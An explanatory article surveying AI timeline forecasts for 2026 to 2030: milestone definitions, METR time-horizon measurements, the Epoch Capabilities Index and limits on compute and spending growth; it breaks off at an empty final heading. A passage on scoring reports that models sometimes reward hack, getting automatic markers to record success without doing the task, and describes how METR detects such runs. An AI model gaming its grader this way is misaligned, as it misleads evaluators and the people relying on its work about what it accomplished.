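# AI capability growth from 2026 to 2030: forecasts, arguments for a pivotal period, and how to weigh early arrival

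## What is claimed about AI in the years 2026 to 2030?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing all of a company's software or doing scientific research without human help. Academics, forecasting groups and AI companies publish them. A government that expects very powerful AI in one year needs to plan differently from one that expects it in twenty-five.

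Published forecasts differed widely in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, expects AI to take over the work of AI research in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The median expert on a standing panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, in 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

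Part of the gap is due to timing, since the panel answered in April and May. As late as August, the AI Futures Project told readers that its timelines had hardly changed. Then, on 5 November, the research group METR published an assessment of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. After 11 weeks there, four METR researchers concluded that AI development at the company was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. People disagree about how far to trust that conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. The magazine also found that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a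 few years, not a few months.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls 2026 to 2030 the pivotal years for AI may mean any of these:

1. AI capabilities will grow fast in this period.
2. AI will cross particular thresholds in this period, such as doing AI research better than people do.
3. The decisions people make in this period will matter more than the ones they make later.

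Fast growth does not mean that any given threshold will be reached before 2030, as the expert panel's forecasts illustrate. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When the survey opened, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours at 80% success, and before it closed, METR added a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, yet the panel still places AGI two decades later. These forecasts are consistent, since a system can handle a day of well-specified coding and be very bad at most other jobs.

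The METR findings on Anthropic are also evidence about growth. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company's benchmark scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). To predict a date for automated research from this, a forecaster also has to assume how far off the threshold is and whether the pace will hold.

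AI could cross major capability thresholds in these years without this being the decisive period. An essay from the newsletter Multiplier compares two forecasts by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. His capability timelines imply roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research and development by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Asked when the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future will be made, he endorsed a much later spread: about 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036, and 40% after that. By his estimates, most of the importance comes after 2032, even though full automation has more likely than not arrived by then. The reasoning is that if people get through the dangerous period, they still have to choose what to do with the technology, and those choices matter a lot too.

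If governments and companies settle the rules for AI development in 2027 and advanced AI arrives in 2040, the early years will still have been the pivotal ones. The same essay suggests that some of the important decisions have probably already been made.

### The milestones, in order

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would give up, which neatly avoids having to decide when a machine is "as good as" an engineer.

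*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines **Automated Coder (AC)** as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could meet this definition and still prefer to keep both its engineers and its AI.

**Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a harder comparison than the one for AC. Research also includes deciding which ideas deserve an experiment, so a company could reach AC well before SAR.

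**Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, both within and outside AI research. Lifland and colleagues describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The next level is superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

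AGI has no fixed place in this order because people define it differently. The AI Futures Project uses TED-AI as its working definition, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, uses the term for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, prefers to forecast "transformative AI", which he defines by its power over the world rather than by a list of jobs.

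| Source | Term | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | AI on the market outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 (April–May 2026) |
| Astral Codex Ten | AGI | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
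| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | AI is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster (November 2026) |
| Forethought | Transformative AI | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead (2026) |

"AGI by 2030" is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses a definition. Ord cites a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that frontier AI already counts as AGI. By that definition the prediction has already come true, though Ord would set the bar a bit higher. By the expert panel's definition it will probably fail. The annual *State of AI Report* ended its 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether that prediction can be graded, complains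 that it has no definition. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was also imprecise, though less so. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the forecast more precise before assigning it a probability.

Ord thinks the vague words can still be useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning a route from the valley can talk sensibly about being inside the cloud, and the question "are we in it yet?" lacks a good answer only in the thin mist at its edge. That seems right, and it also explains why the word "AGI" is harder to use in 2026 than it was in 2016.

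The expert panel and the AI Futures forecasters really do disagree, and their definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The panel's AGI has to be on the market at a tolerable price, and the question resolves only when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. A company could run a superhuman AI researcher in-house for some time without meeting either condition. But TED-AI requires more ability, because it has to be better than top experts, while the panel's AGI has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional. The AI Futures forecasters still give TED-AI between a one-in-three and a two-in-three chance of arriving before 2028.

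### A timeline is a spread of dates

A forecaster who names a single year leaves out most of the forecast, which is a probability distribution over possible dates. For AI, this distribution is nearly always lopsided. It begins abruptly at the present, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past, but it can trail off over a century.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project shows how much this matters. Before his revision in November 2026, his published distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks looked like this, on the figures that Ord gives in his essay for Forethought:

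- The most likely single year (the mode) was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.
- The median, the date with half of the probability on either side, was 2030.
- The 90th percentile lay beyond 2050, so he left a one-in-ten chance that the wait would last more than about 25 years.

All of these describe one man's opinion at one moment. A journalist could honestly report it as "AI by 2028", "AI by 2030" or "possibly not before 2050". Similarly, many outlets took *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), for a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

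Ord thinks much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, while another says ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution.

The same habit can make a small disagreement look like a large one. The AI Futures forecasters say SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed on 18 November 2026, putting the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". Anyone preparing for 2027 would do much the same under either forecast.

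### What the forecast assumes

The AI Futures forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". To get an overall probability, a reader also has to estimate how likely such a slowdown is.

Suppose, for example, a forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Allowing for a slowdown brings the forecast below 50%, even though the forecaster's technical views are the same.

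The condition may not hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the leading companies to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters of his call and Donald Trump among its opponents. Lifland and colleagues also argue for a pause. If they get one and 2027 passes quietly, many people will say their forecast was wrong, even though its condition was not met.

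The expert panel's median date of 2050 is conditional too. It assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Multiplying the two panel medians, which is a rough method, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039, with the chance reaching 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. Quoting the 2050 date without its condition overstates the panel's confidence in AGI by mid-century.

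### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Many arguments for early dates start from a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 months in Kokotajlo's case and 4.5 in Eli Lifland's. Kokotajlo's revision raises the implied growth in the time horizon from about 4.5-fold a year to 8-fold.

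METR's 80% horizon stood at about three hours in May 2026. Kokotajlo estimated that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year of human work, or about 2,000 hours. That is about 650 times longer, a little over nine doublings. The horizon would reach that length in mid-2029 if it doubled every 4 months, or in the summer of 2030 if it doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo had previously set the requirement at three years of work, and going back to that figure would add only about six months at the faster pace. So this disagreement about how capable the machine must be changes the date less than a six-week difference in doubling time does. The calculation leaves out any further speed-up from AI doing research, and any slowdown. Zvi makes the general point that with exponential growth, small changes in acceleration lead to dramatic differences in when things happen.

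Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount, such as from 1 hour to 10 or from 10 to 100. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a shortening doubling time as an upward bend. This makes absolute differences harder to see, because the step from 100 hours to 1,000 is the same height as the step from 1 to 10, even though it adds 900 hours of work rather than 9.

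The figure of 1.9 for Anthropic means that its models' index scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, not that the models are 1.9 times as capable.

### Having the capability and using it

Even if forecasters agreed on when AI would gain a capability, they could still disagree about when it would change people's lives. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. In that time, companies have to release the system, regulators have to allow it, and employers have to fit it to particular work. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it takes less than 10. He compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most of them, though he notes that AI has so far spread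 faster in nearly every way. Together, his middle estimates roughly imply that AI could do the work in 2034 and would be doing half of it in the mid-2040s.

Another gap appears earlier, between passing a test and doing a job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, and finds that the tasks it completes there are much shorter than the benchmark trend implies. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Slow adoption is a poor explanation, because these companies build the models and have strong reasons to use them. If Naam has read the data correctly, the systems themselves are weaker on messy work than on benchmarks.

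The diffusion gap matters more for some milestones than others. For unemployment or economic growth, it could account for most of the wait. It matters little for SAR, because the company that builds an automated researcher can use it immediately. Zvi lists a point of no return among the things "timelines" can refer to, meaning the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. Under that definition, the point could come before AI noticeably affects the wider economy.

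## How fast have AI capabilities been growing?

Forecasts of automated AI research by 2027 rely heavily on one chart, METR's plot of time horizons. Witkin, who attacks the chart in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The horizon of the best public model rose from about four minutes of human work in March 2023 to about twelve hours by February 2026. An index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests has also climbed steadily. Capabilities have clearly been growing fast on tasks that a computer can mark, but it is harder to say how much the growth has sped up or how far it carries over to other work.

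### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

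The AI then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It is a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, which is always shorter than h.

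The horizon is an amount of human labour that an AI can replace (METR, 2026). People often mistake it for the length of time the AI can work by itself, but the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's horizon was a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest, so rerunning the model would not help with the tasks it always failed.

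### The measurements since GPT-4

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR has changed its numbers twice since then. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less.

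| Model | Original tasks | Larger task set, before the correction | After the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | about 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 h (1.8–21) | 5.3 h (2.8–12) | |
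| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | | | about 12 h (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | 16 h or more |

METR's confidence intervals are in brackets. Most of the corrected figures come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026).

GPT-5's estimated horizon has had three different values, though the model itself hasn't changed. The new tasks also changed the trend, because they lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The often-quoted 89-day figure predates the March correction, which lowered the estimates for recent models more than those for older ones, so it is probably a little too short.

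The intervals are very wide at the top of the table. To place a model, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR (2026) had already described the larger set as nearly saturated in its February progress report. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

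METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them as evidence on the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The new test suite has much longer tasks than the old one, and some are more open-ended. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If so, the exponential trend has continued beyond the range that the old tasks could measure.

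### From 16 hours to a working month

Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. The table counts from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed | Month-long tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, before the correction | about 10 months | March 2027 |
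| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026 | about 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | about 24 months | April 2028 |

Starting instead from a 40-hour week in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months gives early July 2027. That is close to the middle row, though METR changed its tasks between the two starting points.

The calculation treats 16 hours as exact, but that was the top of the range METR could measure. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a month.

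It also assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that every doubling is equally hard. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the second assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He replaced the straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time it takes humans with a flexible curve. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that longer tasks in that range are barely more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

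On Lee's figures, growth sped up after models had crossed most of this easy stretch, which suggests that the stretch doesn't explain the fast growth of recent years. The frontier horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which covers most of Fithian's flat range. That took 21 months, a doubling every 6.3 months. The horizon then reached 3 hours with GPT-5 eight months later, a doubling every 3.7 months, on the part of the scale where gains are harder. If Fithian's curve is right, the underlying improvement sped up by more than the doubling times suggest. This comparison rests on three models, so it is weak evidence alone, but it suggests that the seven-month row is too slow.

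To test a model on a month-long task, researchers also have to create the task and work out how long it takes a person. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

### A score built from many tests

A single benchmark doesn't stay useful long enough to show a trend over many years. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, scores collected by Epoch AI rose from 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023 to 60% for o1-mini in September 2024 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. In two years, models went from scoring not far above guessing to having little room left to improve. A test is nearly useless for comparing models when it is so hard that they all score close to zero, or so easy that they all score close to 100%, even if their abilities differ.

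The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical framework behind it, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The framework relies on overlap in which models take which tests. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, while B and C took a hard one. Epoch can use B's two scores to estimate how much harder the second test is, and so compare A with C even though they never took the same test.

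Epoch estimates that the index has grown 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's data. Anthropic's version, which also covers unreleased models, has sped up more sharply. Epoch's and OpenAI's figures cover different periods, so the 2.4-point difference between them is weak evidence of acceleration in the past year.

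A point on the ECI has no natural meaning, so it is hard to say whether 14 points a year is a lot. Naam passes on a useful rule of thumb that, among the models METR had measured, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year is one every 3.7 months. A straight-line rise on the index can therefore describe the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon, and a steady 14 points a year may mean a roughly sevenfold yearly increase in the length of tasks AI can do.

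The index is also a check on sudden jumps in METR's chart. When Mythos Preview appeared on that chart in May, people on social media panicked. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that the model sat close to the existing ECI trend, which is a fair reason to doubt that anything had suddenly changed that month.

AI capabilities seem to have started growing faster in about 2024. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them around when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch warns that the speed-up may be weaker for work that is hard to verify.

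### How far the numbers carry over to real work

Some criticisms of METR's chart concern the level of the trend line, not its slope. Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR itself says its task lengths are probably too long, because the people it hires are new to each project, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would finish sooner. Naam estimates that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. If all the lengths are ten times too long, the true horizons are a tenth of the published ones, but they still double at the same pace. With a doubling time of four months, AI would reach any given threshold about 13 months later than the published trend implies. The error would matter more if it grew with the length of the task, because then the slope would be wrong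 too. METR can't easily rule this out, because it estimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks instead of timing people on them.

Marcus's main objection is that 50% success is a low bar and that the chart doesn't show horizons for 95% or 99%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours (four in Naam's version of the chart), roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. Extrapolating from the fitted logistic curve gives rough estimates for the higher success rates. With horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, β is about 0.85, which puts the 95% horizon at around half an hour and the 99% horizon at around four minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. The 50% horizon may be enough for a company that can check the AI's work and discard failures, but a company that has to act on the first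 answer needs something closer to the 99% horizon.

METR responds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If that's right, requiring more reliability delays when AI reaches a given horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. Going from 3.1 hours to 16 takes about 2.4 doublings, or nine to ten months if the horizon doubles every four months.

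Cheating complicates the scoring. Models sometimes get the automatic marker to record a success without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review each one and decide its score. Their decisions can change the result considerably. For example, if a model appears to succeed on half of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, but reviewers decide that a tenth of all its attempts were cheats and count those as failures, its success rate drops to 40%. If the curve relating success to task length stays equally steep, the 50% horizon falls from 16 hours to about 10. Counting cheats as successes is defensible for some purposes, since a model that found an exploit may also have been able to do the task honestly, but a client who wanted working software would count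 them as failures.

The most serious problem is the choice of tasks. Witkin lists several differences between METR's tasks and real ones that METR's own researchers acknowledge. A computer can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The AI never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks involve a scarce resource, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

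Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR also selected tasks whose answers a computer can check, so growth on them probably overstates growth on other tasks.

The November measurements include a first attempt to test this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is especially relevant to forecasts of automated research, since designing good experiments is a large part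 of a researcher's work. But it is a single measurement, and a score of zero doesn't show how close the models came. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime sceptic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work was needed.

Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used somewhat rougher data to look at other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. So the chart is decent evidence that AI is improving quickly at many things, but poor evidence of how good it is at any particular job outside software.

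Even inside AI companies, agents do much less well on real work than benchmarks suggest. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). METR's headline figures usually give the length of task that a model completes half the time. If its working-week figure does too, it is more than ten times the length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time. A high score on the ECI doesn't ensure good performance on real work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

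## How long can compute, money and power keep growing this fast?

AI capabilities have grown quickly partly because companies use far more computing power, or compute, every year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 625. The supply of money, electricity and chips can't grow that fast for long, so some forecasters argue that AI is passing possible thresholds faster now than it will in the 2030s. If a threshold mainly requires more compute, AI is more likely to cross it in any given year before about 2030 than in any later year.

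### The argument from unsustainable growth

Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued in 2025 that AI's rapid growth would run into several limits at once. Each year, companies were using about four times as much compute for training, and better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective. *Effective compute*, the product of the two, was therefore growing about 12-fold a year, and Todd expected this to last until about 2028. The largest technology companies could afford a $10 billion training run, but the model two generations later would cost trillions. One more tenfold increase in AI chips after 2028 would raise their share of US electricity from about 4% to about 40%. Each algorithmic discovery also makes the next one harder, and companies had kept up the pace by hiring. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in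 2025.

Todd concluded that either AI would be contributing seriously to its own development by about 2030, or progress would slow a lot. He thought the two were about equally likely, though he said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems was on course to grow 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from bigger budgets, because a dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much computing power as it did the year before. If a system costs about $25 billion in 2026, the same trend implies $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov finds $140 billion borderline plausible, but doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has crossed important capability thresholds by then. Once budgets stop growing, training compute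 would grow only 1.4-fold a year. After growing about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, it would take until about 2050 to grow another 2,000-fold.

One commenter on Nesov's essay expects a milder slowdown, because chip production would keep expanding. At the commenter's middle estimate of 1.56-fold growth a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 22. Another commenter points out that progress lags behind compute, because companies need time to learn to use larger systems well. If compute growth dropped sharply by 2029, this commenter would not expect progress to be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

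Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, finds that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could each keep growing at their recent pace until 2030. The largest models of 2030 would then use about 10^29 arithmetic operations in training, 1,000 times as many as the leading models of 2025. This forecast is more optimistic than Nesov's for 2028 to 2030, but doesn't conflict with it for later years. By Epoch AI's figures, a frontier training run was using about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips, and the compute used in such runs was growing 4- to 5-fold a year while installed capacity grew 2.3-fold. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and capacity growth stayed the same, a single run would need every AI chip in the world by early 2031.

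### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that some amount of effective compute is enough to reach a milestone, but nobody knows how much. It could be anywhere from today's level to 12 tenfold increases above it, with each tenfold increase equally likely to be the one that reaches the milestone. These numbers are only illustrative.

If compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 1.2 factors of ten. Each year covers a tenth of the range and so adds 10 percentage points to the chance of having reached the milestone, which comes to 40% by the end of the fourth year. If growth then falls to 0.4 factors of ten a year, each later year adds only about 3.3 percentage points.

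The table shows results under different assumptions. The last two rows include the possibility that the milestone requires a new idea, which has a 2% chance of arriving each year regardless of how much compute is available.

| What the milestone needs | Chance in each of the first four years | Total after four years | Chance in each later year | Time until the total reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
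| Up to 6 more factors of ten | 20% | 80% | 6.7% | 2.5 years |
| Up to 12 | 10% | 40% | 3.3% | 7 years |
| Up to 24 | 5% | 20% | 1.7% | 22 years |
| Up to 12, or a new idea (equally likely) | 6% | 24% | 2.7% | about 14 years |
| A new idea only | 2% | 8% | 2% | 25 years |

In the rows that depend only on compute, the milestone is always three times as likely to arrive in an early year as in a later one, because 1.2 is three times 0.4. But the chance of reaching it within four years runs from 20% to 80%, depending on how wide the range is. The argument from unsustainable growth therefore supports the claim that the chance per year will fall after 2030 much more strongly than it supports any particular probability of arrival by 2030. Epoch AI says that nobody knows how much more scaling AGI would take or whether it also needs new algorithms.

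The "new idea" rows are probably a little unfair to Todd. Researchers find new ideas by running experiments, which need compute and staff, and both are growing unusually fast. If so, the chance of finding a new idea would also fall after 2030.

In the 12-factor case, a forecaster who reaches the start of the fourth year without seeing the milestone should put the chance of it arriving that year at 14% (10% out of the remaining 70%). If it doesn't arrive then either, the chance for the fifth year is under 6%. Not seeing it by the end of 2030 would be a good reason to expect a long wait.

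### Compute and spending

The five-fold growth in training compute is an average since 2020. The most recent part of the trend is poorly measured because companies publish little about their newest models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the trend.

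The supply of chips is easier to track. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and keep growing 4-fold a year while the world's stock grows 3-fold, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips allows.

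Nesov's trend has held up at individual sites so far. He expected a training system in 2026 with the power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, the chip that researchers use as a common unit. By November 2026 the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had the equivalent of 1.5 million. The next step looks harder, because the trend implies about 15 million in 2028, while Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million that January. A later forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, forecasts training systems of only 2 gigawatts in 2028, compared with 5 if the 2022–2026 trend continued. Companies can partly make up the shortfall by training one model across several sites, as Google has already done.

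Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put the year's capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion, and said this still wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI expected annualised spending across the whole industry to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US GDP.

Chip performance per dollar now improves about 1.49-fold a year, so growing compute 4-fold a year requires spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's present output. If spending instead grows 70% a year, as the hyperscalers' spending has recently, it reaches $4.9 trillion in 2030. That may be possible if AI is earning a great deal by then, but spending seems unlikely to keep growing at that rate for another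 three years.

Epoch AI concludes that compute scaling is not sustainable unless the world changes fundamentally soon, but it does not expect a "wall" in 2029. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still find better methods. So a drop to a third of the earlier pace, as in the illustrative calculation, is a more sensible assumption than a complete stop.

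Whether the slowdown starts in 2028 or 2030 also makes little difference. If compute grows 5-fold for two years and then 3-fold for two, the four-year total in the 12-factor case falls from 40% to about 36%. The width of the range matters far more, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

### Who pays

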